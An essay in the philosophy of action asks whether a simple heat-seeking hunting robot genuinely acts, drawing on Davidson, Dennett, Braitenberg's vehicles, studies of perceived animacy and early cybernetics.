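# Does a hunting robot act, or only appear to? Self-movement, energy and programmed goals as tests of agency

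## The question, and three reasons for saying no

In philosophy, agency is the power to act, and the philosophy of action is the study of what acting is and which things can do it. Adult human beings are the standard example of agents. Most people would add cats, and many would add ants. Machines are a disputed case. Engineers have built robots that search for a moving target, follow it and catch it, and their movements can look very like those of a hunting animal. Sceptics say that such a robot only moves as a hunter would and performs no action of its own. Others think that a fairly simple machine could have a simple kind of agency. The dispute also concerns animals and people, since a reason for denying agency to the robot is a bad one if it applies equally to them.

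### A robot and a cat

The hunting robot is an imaginary example, about the size of a shoebox. It stands on a castor and two driven wheels, each with its own electric motor. It has two heat sensors at the front, one on the left and one on the right, and a filter behind them screens out heat from stationary sources such as radiators. The robot runs on a battery that its owner charges overnight from a wall socket.

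The circuit between the sensors and the motors steers the robot. When neither sensor registers anything, the robot rolls in wide circles. When one sensor registers more warmth than the other, the wheel on the opposite side turns faster, so the robot swings toward the warmer side. When the two readings match, it drives straight ahead. A switch in the bumper cuts the motors at the first touch.

On a kitchen floor with a mouse, this machine circles until the mouse crosses in front of it, then turns and drives towards it. When the mouse darts left, the left reading rises and the robot turns left. The chase ends when the robot bumps into the mouse, unless the mouse gets behind a cupboard first. In that case both readings fall to zero and the robot goes back to circling, because no part of the circuit stores where the mouse went.

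The natural comparison for a hunting robot is a cat stalking a bird, an example philosophers of action have used for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* opens with a scale of cases. Fire is active when it burns a log, while the log is passive, but ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that fire does not. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and told the reader to look at a stalking cat.

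O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, gives a longer example of such a cat. A hungry cat sees a pigeon, her mouth waters, and she begins to stalk it. When she notices a large dog coming towards the pigeon, she stops, crouches, retreats to lie in the sun, and watches to see whether the dog will move off. O'Brien stipulates that this cat cannot weigh options or judge that going on would be a mistake. The cat finds the dog threatening, and her fear leads directly to the retreat.

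The hunting robot would do worse in the same yard. A dog is warm and moves, so if the dog gave the stronger reading, the robot would move towards it. O'Brien's stipulations matter for the comparison because they rule out the easy explanation that the cat does better by thinking the matter over.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether the robot hunts contains several questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

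In a loose sense, the robot plainly does things. It turns, rolls and bumps into mice. This is all behaviour, meaning any change a thing makes or undergoes in relation to its surroundings, whether or not the change is an action. Agreeing that the robot does things in this sense commits us to little, because things with no claim to agency also do things in this sense. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, mentions vinegar that curdles milk and the sun that causes sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that, on this very broad usage, agency is virtually everywhere.

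Does the hunting robot act? An action is something an agent does, rather than something that merely happens in it or to it. A man who is knocked down by a gust of wind and gets up again acts only in getting up. Ferrero also says that an agent moving towards a goal typically adjusts when something gets in the way, persists through some interference, and stops on reaching the goal. The robot's behaviour fits that description fairly well. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom however often someone nudges it, and few would call that an action. Ferrero raises the same worry about physical systems that tend towards equilibrium, and leaves open whether a pattern of outward movement could ever be enough for action or whether the agent must have some inner representation of the goal.

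Does it act intentionally? An intentional action is one that an agent does for a reason or in carrying out an intention. Ferrero distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "intentional". In the weak sense, it means little more than purposive, perhaps with a mental representation of the goal, and applies to many animals. In the strong sense, it applies to agents who, like adult humans, can understand a goal as a goal, plan for it, know what they are doing, and give reasons when asked. A cat might act intentionally in the weak sense but not the strong one.

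The last two questions can have different answers, even in ordinary life. Someone comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar. The person did alert the burglar, but not intentionally. On what philosophers call the standard conception of action, alerting the burglar counts as an action only because of its tie to something the person did intentionally, namely turning on the light. If that is right, a thing that never acts intentionally never acts at all, so answering no to the third question means answering no to the second. Critics of the standard conception think there can be agents that are not capable of intentional action, and much of the argument about simple robots depends on whether they are right.

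Consciousness and moral responsibility are separate questions from whether something acts. O'Brien tentatively suggests that every intentional agent has a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that agent, but allows that there may be artificial agents without experience. A creature can also evidently act without being answerable for what it does. Ferrero observes that a dog chasing someone may have reasons for the chase, though nobody could ask the dog to justify it or hold the dog to account.

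### Wittgenstein's subtraction

The best-known way of asking what makes something an action comes from Wittgenstein. Whenever someone raises an arm, the arm also goes up. Wittgenstein asked what remains of the raising once we take away the arm's upward movement. On a common reading, the puzzle is about two movements that look the same from outside. In one, a man raises his arm, and in the other, his arm rises because somebody tickles him in his sleep. Only the first is an action, so it should involve some further factor.

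Early modern writers such as Descartes, Hobbes and Hume held that the further factor is a desire or an act of will that causes the movement. Wittgenstein distrusted this answer. In the remarks around the puzzle, he denied that a wish is an instrument for getting one's arm to move, and he described voluntary movement partly by the absence of surprise when the arm goes up. Several later philosophers agree with him that an action does not divide into a bare movement plus an extra ingredient. The common reading of the puzzle is therefore contested, but it has set the terms of most later discussion.

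The distinction between acting and merely moving also applies easily to machines. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to a robot arm in reply to the philosopher John Searle. For Searle, my raising my arm differs from its just going up because my intention helps cause the movement when I raise it. Hauser pointed out that people similarly distinguish between a robot raising its arm and someone else lifting the arm. So either robots deserve credit for intentions, or intention is not what distinguishes actions from mere movements.

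The same contrast applies to the hunting robot. Its owner can pick it up and point it at the mouse, or it can turn towards the mouse using its own sensors and motors. The robot turns in both cases, but only the second involves a working link from the mouse's position to the wheels. The two sides disagree about whether a link like this is what makes an arm's rising an action.

### Beliefs, desires and a climber

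The most widely accepted account of intentional action is the causal theory, which Donald Davidson pioneered in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Larry, who wants a haircut, believes he can get one at Gus's barbershop, and goes there. The desire supplies an end and the belief supplies a means. Together they show what counted in favor of going, from Larry's point of view. Davidson called such a pair a primary reason.

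Suppose that Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. This desire and belief give him as good a reason for the trip as the first pair does. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, there must be some difference between a reason he merely had and the reason he acted on. Davidson argued that the difference is causal. The desire for a haircut, with the matching belief, caused Larry to go, and the desire for soda did not. On this theory, an intentional action is a bodily movement caused by mental states that also make sense of it.

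Later causal theorists changed the list of mental states. Michael Bratman argued that intentions settle and control conduct in a way that desires do not, and many causal theories now place an intention between the desire and the movement. Other philosophers reject the causal approach. Some follow Elizabeth Anscombe in explaining intentional action through the agent's knowledge of what he or she is doing.

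Davidson himself found the hardest problem for the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of both by loosening his hold. Having this desire and this belief unnerves him so badly that his hold loosens. The case has every element of the theory, because his desire and belief give him a reason for exactly the movement they cause. Yet he lost his grip rather than letting the other man go. Philosophers call the route from mind to movement in such cases a deviant, or wayward, causal chain.

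The obvious remedy is to require that the mental states cause the movement in the right way, but it is hard to say what the right way is without assuming the notion of action. Davidson doubted that anyone could. Alfred Mele proposed that forming the intention must be the movement's immediate cause, with no attack of nerves in between. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith looked instead to the movement's sensitivity to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would try something else if he realised that a latch fastened the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would make no such adjustments. Harry Frankfurt, who thought that even a spider can direct its own movements, argued that what counts is guidance, meaning control of the movement while it is under way so that it can be corrected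 if it goes wrong. He thought it was a mistake to focus on what comes before the movement.

The climber has a belief and a desire, but nothing guides his hand as it loosens. The hunting robot's turn is guided throughout, since each dart of the mouse changes the readings, and the wheels adjust in response. But the robot seems to lack beliefs and desires. If guidance alone were enough for action, the robot would have a good claim to act, but the causal theory also requires mental states.

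For a causal theorist, whether the robot acts depends on whether it has any mental states. One might call the higher left-hand reading a belief that the mouse is on the left, and the wiring that turns the robot a desire to reach it. Whether this description is literally true depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Daniel Dennett holds that describing a system in such terms is appropriate when the description successfully predicts its behaviour. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. Realists about the mind also require internal states that actually represent the world, and they find it far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

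A strict standard, however, can exclude the cat as well as the robot. Davidson's does, because he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Even a milder standard may exclude the cat, since it can be hard to tell a desire, which represents what the creature wants, from a drive, which simply pushes behaviour one way or another. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives sometimes explain behaviour just as well as desires do.

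Partly for this reason, some recent work on agency starts with simpler behaviour. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of anything more elementary, and asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to be genuine agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues had proposed such conditions in 2009. Their minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its interactions with them according to a goal or norm and sustains itself through its metabolism. It needs no mental states. Bacteria qualify, but existing artificial systems do not, because they have no metabolism. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead draws the boundary at the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. A machine could in principle meet this definition, but the hunting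 robot does not, because its circuit only compares two present readings. Starting with simpler behaviour therefore reopens the question of whether the robot acts, but the answer may still be no.

### The case against the robot

Some reasons for denying that a robot can act do not depend on any particular theory of mind. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reports that philosophical sceptics are puzzled by the assumption that a robot can act of its own accord. They ask why anyone should think a mere artefact could do that, however complicated it became. Three arguments recur on their behalf, namely that the robot does not cause its own motion, that its energy comes from outside, and that somebody else gave it its goals.

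To succeed, each of these reasons must exclude the robot without also excluding animals or people. An objector might deny that animals are agents, as Davidson's view of belief and desire suggests one should. But anyone who is not sceptical about agency altogether accepts that ordinary people are agents, so an argument that ruled them out would have a false premise.

The objection from self-movement has the longest history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace it to Aristotle, who characterised behaviour as self-movement, that is, movement with its source in the agent. As an argument against the robot it runs:

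1. A thing acts only if its movement has its source in the thing itself.
2. The hunting robot's movement has its source elsewhere, in the mouse whose warmth sets off each turn and in the people who built the circuit and switched it on.
3. Therefore the hunting robot does not act.

This argument passes the test only if there is a sense of "source" in which the robot's turn begins outside the robot while the cat's pounce begins inside the cat, even though a bird set off the pounce and two other cats produced the cat. Unpredictability alone does not supply that sense, because the first premise requires more than a lack of outside control. O'Brien imagines a computer whose designer gave it a desire-like state. When the computer receives certain information, there is an 80 per cent chance that the state is suppressed and a 20 per cent chance that it goes on to produce behaviour. The designer no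 longer determines the outcome, but O'Brien doubts that this puts the computer in control of what it does.

A different complaint concerns the battery.

1. A thing acts only if it moves by its own power.
2. The hunting robot moves entirely on energy that someone else put into it.
3. Therefore the hunting robot does not act.

Cats and people also take in all their energy from outside, as food, and other people feed infants and some hospital patients. The objector has to find a difference between charging and eating that matters to whether a thing acts, and that still lets a kitten living on its mother's milk count as acting. The metabolic condition that Barandiaran and colleagues impose is one candidate, since an organism uses what it takes in to maintain its own body, whereas a charged battery only runs the motors.

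The remaining argument concerns the robot's goals. A derived goal is one that a thing has only because a designer or user has it.

1. A thing acts, or at any rate acts intentionally, only if the goal it pursues is its own.
2. The hunting robot's goal of touching warm moving things is a derived goal.
3. Therefore the hunting robot does not act, or at any rate does not act intentionally, and whatever purpose there is in the chase belongs to its designer.

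This argument can succeed in its weaker form while failing in its stronger one, because a thing might act in pursuit of a goal that it got from somebody else. The cat did not choose to want birds either, so an objector who wants to exclude the robot and keep the cat has to explain why a goal from an engineer is any less the robot's own than a goal from evolution is the cat's. The objector also has to explain what this implies about the goals people took over from their parents. O'Brien treats the two origins alike, proposing that an intentional agent must have some causal independence from its desire-like states, whether they came from a designer or from its biology.

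## Moving dots and simple vehicles that look like hunters

The best evidence that the robot acts is its appearance. Anyone who watched it swing round after a darting mouse would find it natural to say that it was trying to catch the mouse. But that impression is weaker evidence the more easily something that is not hunting can produce it. Psychologists have studied how easily this happens since the 1940s.

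### Cardboard shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed people a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They cut the shapes out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate, and moved them a short distance after each exposure. In one scene, the large triangle goes around the rectangle twice behind the other two shapes.

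Thirty-four undergraduates, all women, watched the film twice and wrote down what happened in it. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The others all wrote about living things, people in most of the reports and birds in two. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, the two men fight, and the girl goes indoors to get out of the way. Nineteen viewers told a connected story. Everyone except the geometrical viewer said the large triangle chased the other two shapes.

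Heider and Simmel told the 36 viewers in a second group to treat the shapes as people, so this group's answers show how much viewers agreed but not whether the impression arises unprompted. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive", "quarrelsome" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said the disc went into the rectangle out of fear or for protection. A third group, of 44, saw the film run backwards. All but two again described human actions, though they too were answering questions about what kind of person each shape was. Their stories varied much more than the second group's. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner who escapes from his executioner. The shapes had not changed, so the order and timing of the movements must have made the large triangle look like a bully.

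In the first group, the viewers who saw living things all described the shapes as moving the door, never the door as moving the shapes. They had sorted the objects on the screen into those that start movements and those that other things move. The objection from self-movement relies on the same distinction, and these viewers drew it even though Heider and Simmel had moved every object.

However, written stories are weak evidence of what people see, because a viewer might see only three shapes sliding about and decide that a story is the easiest way to describe them.

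### How far a wolf can stray

Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, tested how accurately viewers could detect a chase. Viewers watched several discs move around a screen and had to say whether one was chasing another. On some trials, one disc, which the researchers called the wolf, was pursuing another, the sheep. The researchers varied how directly the wolf pursued the sheep.

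They named this measure chasing subtlety. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task*, a later experiment, also uses it and defines it as how far the chaser deviates from a direct, "heat-seeking" path to its target. At 0 degrees the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees it may head up to 30 degrees to either side of that line. Viewers detected the chases easily when the limit was 30 degrees or less, and did markedly worse at 60.

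A wolf with a limit of 60 degrees still pursues the sheep efficiently, but viewers find it much harder to spot. When its heading is θ degrees off the direct line to a stationary sheep, it approaches at cos θ times its speed. If it takes every permitted heading equally often, it approaches at an average of about 95 per cent of its speed with a limit of 30 degrees, and about 83 per cent with a limit of 60.

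In another task, people steered the sheep themselves and tried to avoid a wolf hidden among the other discs. They did worst against wolves that moved directly enough to catch them, but not so directly that they noticed the pursuit. An object can therefore pursue a target without appearing to.

The opposite mistake, seeing a chase where there is none, is just as easy to produce. In a 2010 experiment that Westfall discusses in *Perceiving Agency*, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl had participants move a cursor around a screen full of small V-shaped darts that drifted at random. When every dart kept its point turned towards the cursor, the darts looked like a pack chasing it, an illusion the researchers named the wolfpack effect. The illusion disappeared when every dart pointed 90 degrees away from the cursor.

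They also measured how the illusion affected people's performance. Participants had to avoid the darts and a bright red wolf that really did chase them. They did best when the darts pointed at right angles to their cursor, significantly worse when the darts pointed at the wolf, and worse still when the darts pointed at the cursor. The darts moved at random whichever way they pointed, so participants had every reason to ignore the pointing, but evidently they could not. Westfall takes this as a sign that people see the darts as animate rather than merely infer that they are, and adds that the impression persists even when one tries to see the darts as lifeless.

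Jay Pratt and colleagues showed viewers four objects that bounced predictably around a screen until one changed direction without hitting anything. After this single turn, viewers were faster to notice a change to that object than to the others. People seem to attend to whatever appears to have moved itself, although here a computer program had set every object's course.

Some later work suggests that seeing a chase takes more effort than the wolfpack effect implies. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object on the screen slowed people's search for a chase about twice as much as their search for objects of the same colour. People had to look through the display a few objects at a time to find a chase. Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, combine the two findings in a model where a search across the whole display picks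 out movements that look goal-directed, and a more selective process then infers the goals of the chosen objects. Some of the variation may come from the viewer, since Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the supernatural*, found that perceiving animacy in motion is related to having spiritual experiences.

Westfall argues that when people see something as animate, they are seeing it as an agent. If so, the wolfpack effect is an illusion in the ordinary sense, like seeing a straight stick as bent. That leaves open whether seeing the hunting robot as an agent is also an illusion. The darts on the screen had no sensors, and the cursor's position did not affect where they went, whereas the robot's sensors steer it towards the mouse.

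### Two sensors and two motors

Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, worked out what happens when such a link is very simple. His *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), now a classic in the teaching of robotics, is a series of thought experiments about small machines. Shalizi notes in a review that all of the vehicles could be built, and that engineers built some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

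Vehicle 1 has one sensor and one motor, and the motor runs faster as the sensor registers more heat. Braitenberg suggested that if you saw it swimming in a pond, you would say it was restless and disliked warm water. According to the notes in *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, he also expected you to call it alive, because you had never seen dead matter move like that.

Vehicle 2 has two light sensors at the front, left and right, and two motors at the back, each driving the wheel on its own side. Braitenberg connected each sensor to the motor on the same side in Vehicle 2a and to the motor on the opposite side in Vehicle 2b. In both versions, stronger light on a sensor makes the connected motor run faster.

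Suppose the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, and each unit of light on a sensor adds 1 centimetre per second to the speed of the wheel it drives. The vehicle's forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds. Its rate of turn, in radians per second, is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. A lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 12 and the right sensor reads 8.

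| Vehicle and moment | Left and right sensors | Left and right wheels (cm/s) | Forward speed (cm/s) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (uncrossed), at the start | 12 and 8 | 12 and 8 | 10 | 23° per second to the right, away from the lamp |
| 2b (crossed), at the start | 12 and 8 | 8 and 12 | 10 | 23° per second to the left, towards the lamp |
| 2a, later and further off | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 4.5 | 6° per second to the right |
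| 2b, later and closer | 30 and 28 | 28 and 30 | 29 | 11° per second to the left |

The uncrossed vehicle, 2a, turns away from the lamp and slows down as the light fades. The crossed vehicle, 2b, turns towards the lamp and speeds up as both sensors get more light, until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg wrote that you would call Vehicle 2a a coward and Vehicle 2b aggressive, since 2b charges at sources of light as if it wanted to destroy them.

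If the lamp is exactly straight ahead, both vehicles drive into it. If a small bump leaves the lamp slightly to the left, the uncrossed vehicle turns further right, away from the lamp, while the crossed vehicle turns left until the two readings match again. The crossed vehicle's response is a simple case of negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal state drives a correction.

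The vehicle behaves differently again if the sign of the connection is changed, so that light slows the wheels. Each wheel now runs at 40 centimetres per second minus its sensor's reading, and the wires are uncrossed. With the lamp ahead and to the left, the left wheel runs at 28 and the right wheel at 32, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp. This time it slows down as it gets closer, and stops facing the light. Braitenberg said that it loves the light. Crossing the wires produces what he called an explorer, which lingers near the light but turns away and moves on.

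Bleeker (2017) quotes Braitenberg's description of Vehicle 3c, which has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. The vehicle avoids hot places and smashes light bulbs, and it looks as if it knows that bulbs heat their surroundings. But one pair of wires turns it away from heat and another turns it towards light, and none of its wiring connects bulbs with heat. An observer who concludes that it smashes bulbs because it avoids heat has added that connection.

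Braitenberg concluded that people who try to work out a mechanism from its behaviour tend to overestimate its complexity. Shalizi writes that Braitenberg called this the law of uphill analysis in his book. It is easier to design a machine that behaves in a certain way than to work out from the behaviour how the machine is built.

The hunting robot is Vehicle 2b with heat sensors, plus the filter, the circling and the switch in the bumper. Its steering needs only the crossed wires. Bleeker objects to the reaction some people may have on learning this, that the robot is a fake, because the vehicle "is not pretending anything" but responding to what it meets according to its wiring. Simple causal responses might also produce some of what people take for intelligence in living things. Braitenberg's vehicles show that a watcher cannot safely infer a complicated mind from a convincing chase, but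 they leave open whether a thing with simple wiring can have a goal, because nobody has yet said what having a goal requires.

### Goals and prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives an answer in which the wiring matters much less. He begins with ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it is made of and how it is put together, then applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker intended. People who set an alarm clock can all predict when it will ring, though hardly any of them know whether it uses springs or a battery.

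Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This method works on people nearly all the time. It works on mammals well enough for designing traps, and on chess computers, which will not take a knight if that would lose them a rook. Dennett even applies it to clams and to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

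Dennett holds that to be a true believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. He rejects the distinction most people would draw between thermostats, which it is useful to describe as having beliefs and desires, and people, who literally have them. The stance ascribes desires as well as beliefs, so his account also covers having goals. If treating the hunting robot as wanting to touch the mouse yielded enough good predictions, the robot would really want to touch it.

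Dennett himself raises the objection that this makes everything a believer, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that we learn nothing from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up a belief and a desire to fit.

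The hunting robot does better than the lectern, because somebody who has never seen the circuit can predict that the robot will turn left if the mouse runs left and stop when it touches the mouse. But the predictions soon go wrong. A hunter that wants a mouse and has just seen it run behind a cupboard should go to the cupboard or wait beside it, whereas the robot goes back to circling. We can still describe the robot as a hunter if we add that it believes only in mice it can currently sense, but each such qualification brings the description closer to a plain account of the circuit.

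Dennett thinks the thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices. Its states are about the boiler only because somebody connected it to one. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. As such links with the world multiply, it gets harder to move the device to another job without reorganising its insides. Eventually, Dennett says, practically only one reading of its states makes sense, and the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

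By this measure the hunting robot is close to the simple thermostat. If its owner replaced the heat sensors with light sensors, the same circuit would chase a moving torch. A higher reading from its left sensor is about a mouse only because the robot usually meets mice on the kitchen floor. If a robot remembered where mice went, recognised them by sight as well as by warmth, and waited at holes, its states would be much harder to interpret as being about anything else. On Dennett's view it would have a richer goal than the hunting robot, but there would be no sharp line between them.

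### Is the goal in the robot or in the eye of the observer?

A realist about goals will say that Dennett has changed the subject from whether the robot has a goal to whether it is useful to describe it as having one. That usefulness depends on who is using the description. The robot's owner finds it helpful to say that the robot wants the mouse, but the engineer who drew the circuit can do without it. Since the engineer's knowledge doesn't change the robot, whether it has a goal must depend on some fact about the robot, not on the usefulness of the description.

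Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He uses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick to show that his view avoids this. In it, Martians know physics so well that they can predict every movement of every human body from the particles alone. They don't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. The question is whether it follows that, for the Martians, we have no beliefs.

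According to Dennett, the Martians would be missing something real. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers as he dials, yet they may not see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or that other people could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

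He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what happens next. They observe Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen and tell her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian can predict the same thing, but only by calculating the whole journey, including how the car slows down at a junction five miles away and so avoids a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian if it knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

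The hunting robot's behaviour has a pattern of this kind. However the mouse runs, the robot usually ends up near it, though its wheels turn differently each time. Somebody who tracked every electron in the circuit but never noticed this would have missed something about the robot.

This answers the charge that the goal exists only in the observer's mind, but it does not show that the pattern amounts to a goal. The marble that keeps returning to the bottom of its bowl shows a pattern just as real. Dennett would probably say that the intentional stance adds nothing in the marble's case, as in the lectern's. But he excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do, and his Martians already know what we will do. He cannot count observers' knowledge in the first case and dismiss it in the second. His account of the improved thermostat gives him a better answer, because it refers to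 how many links a system has with the world and how those links fit together. These are facts about the system, and a realist can accept them.

Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, extends the dispute from beliefs to agency. A follower of Dennett could say that agents are the things it is useful to treat as agents, by considering what they have perceived and what their goals are. The difference between agents and other things would then be a matter of degree. Steward compares this with the view that an agent has the power to settle what happens, that is, to bring about something that nothing earlier had fixed. Her test case is the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs. If the temperature and acidity of the water, and a few other factors, fully determine where it goes, then nothing is left for the paramecium to settle. She suggests that it would then belong with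 robots and self-driving cars. By contrast, we may be more inclined to think that a cow wandering across a field need not have moved exactly as it did.

If this view is right, a watcher could not identify an agent by how it moves. A robot whose circuit fixed every turn might wander across a field in the same way as a cow that settled its own path. Steward says that much more needs to be explained about how a movement could be neither determined nor a matter of chance. But her view does give the realist the fact they wanted, one about the creature itself that does not depend on how useful anyone finds it to treat the creature as an agent.

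### A robot that shoots at blue

A thought experiment from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, poses some difficulty for both positions. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Yvain (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot rolls forward a little, sweeps the camera around, and measures how blue the image is. When the blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue area, and moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal was to rid the world of blue objects.

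The robot then enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world should destroy the projector. Instead, the robot fires through the hologram, with no effect, and does the same on every later visit. Next, someone fits a colour-inverting lens over its camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this or correct for it, and from then on it shoots at yellow things.

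Yvain also gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but cannot change the program. The module understands what a hologram is, but the robot keeps firing at the hologram. Yvain concludes that the robot was never minimising anything, that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that the goal of destroying blue things belonged only to whoever commissioned it.

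Dennett's test also counts against the goal, since predictions based on it fail in the room with the hologram and under the lens. If the robot instead wanted to reduce the amount of blue that its camera registers, it could turn the camera away from blue things, but it never does. Saying that it wants to shoot at whatever registers as blue predicts everything it does but only repeats the program, so treating the robot as a rational agent adds nothing. Yvain compares such patched-up goals to overfitting a curve, which means adding complications to a formula until it passes through every point.

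Yvain thinks the robot never had a goal and that the hologram showed it was a mistake to attribute one to it. But a follower of Dennett can say that, in the surroundings it was built for, the robot had a goal in the same thin sense as the thermostat, and that there was never anything more to be mistaken about.

Failing such a test does not by itself show that a thing has no goals. A cat will chase a laser pointer's spot across a carpet, although there is nothing to catch and the way to stop the spot is to deal with the hand holding the pointer. Few people conclude from this that cats never try to catch anything. The cat may just be mistaken about the spot. The reason to doubt that the blue-shooting robot has goals is that no information changes what it does, even when its own side module has that information.

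In a comment under the post, Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, raises the opposite difficulty by imagining a robot that behaves in the same way but works differently inside. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and ranks outcomes by how little blue they contain. This robot does choose its shots for the sake of a result, yet it might well fire at the hologram for ever, because it always predicts that the next shot will work. Since the two robots behave alike by stipulation, an observer could tell them apart only by looking inside. For a realist who thinks that having a goal means representing a result and choosing what leads to it, this internal difference is the one that matters.

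The hunting robot can be tested in similar ways. If its owner drags a hot-water bottle across the kitchen on a string, the robot will chase it. If its owner swaps the leads from the two sensors, the crossed wiring becomes uncrossed, and the robot becomes Braitenberg's coward, steering away from every mouse it meets. It will still be doing so a month later, because no part of the circuit registers whether it catches one. An observer could not have learned this from watching the original chase. But if the robot kept up with a mouse through many sudden turns, the observer could infer that there is almost certainly a working connection between the mouse's position and the robot's wheels, which the drifting darts of the wolfpack experiment lacked.

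## A torpedo that seeks its target

Acoustic torpedoes entered service in 1943, during the Second World War. They used underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as many animals do. They compared such machines with a striking snake, a bloodhound on a trail and a cat chasing a mouse.

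Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to an attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. Their co-author, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, knew how living bodies regulate themselves. The seven-page paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

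### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and his co-authors proposed to study a thing by what affects it and what it does in response, leaving aside how it is built. They admitted that their sense of "behaviour" was too broad to be useful, so they divided behaviour up in four steps.

They first defined behaviour as active when the object itself supplies the energy for its reaction. The object may have stored energy that came from elsewhere, as long as the input does not power the output directly. A thrown stone behaves passively because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy that remains outside it, in the moving air.

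"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A roulette wheel fails this test because it is designed to have no goal. A clock also fails, because although it is designed for a purpose, its movement does not head towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. The paper treats the torpedo as different because seeking a target is part of how it works.

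They then asked whether signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way. If so, they called the behaviour teleological, an old word for explanation by ends. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because it is over before nerve impulses can travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine can also be set to hit a lamp without being sensitive to light.

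The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. The bloodhound does not predict while trailing, according to the paper, because a smell gives it only spatial information. Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions by order. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it must foresee only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must foresee the stone's path too, and shooting with a bow or a sling is more complicated still.

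The hunting robot's chase is active, purposeful and teleological, but not predictive. In the classification, it ranks with the amoeba and, as far as feedback goes, above the snake's strike. But few people would conclude that the robot has a better claim to agency than the snake. A movement can be an action even if it can't be corrected once it has started, as when someone swats a fly. The classification sorts behaviour by the kind of control involved, and having more control in one movement need not strengthen a thing's claim to agency.

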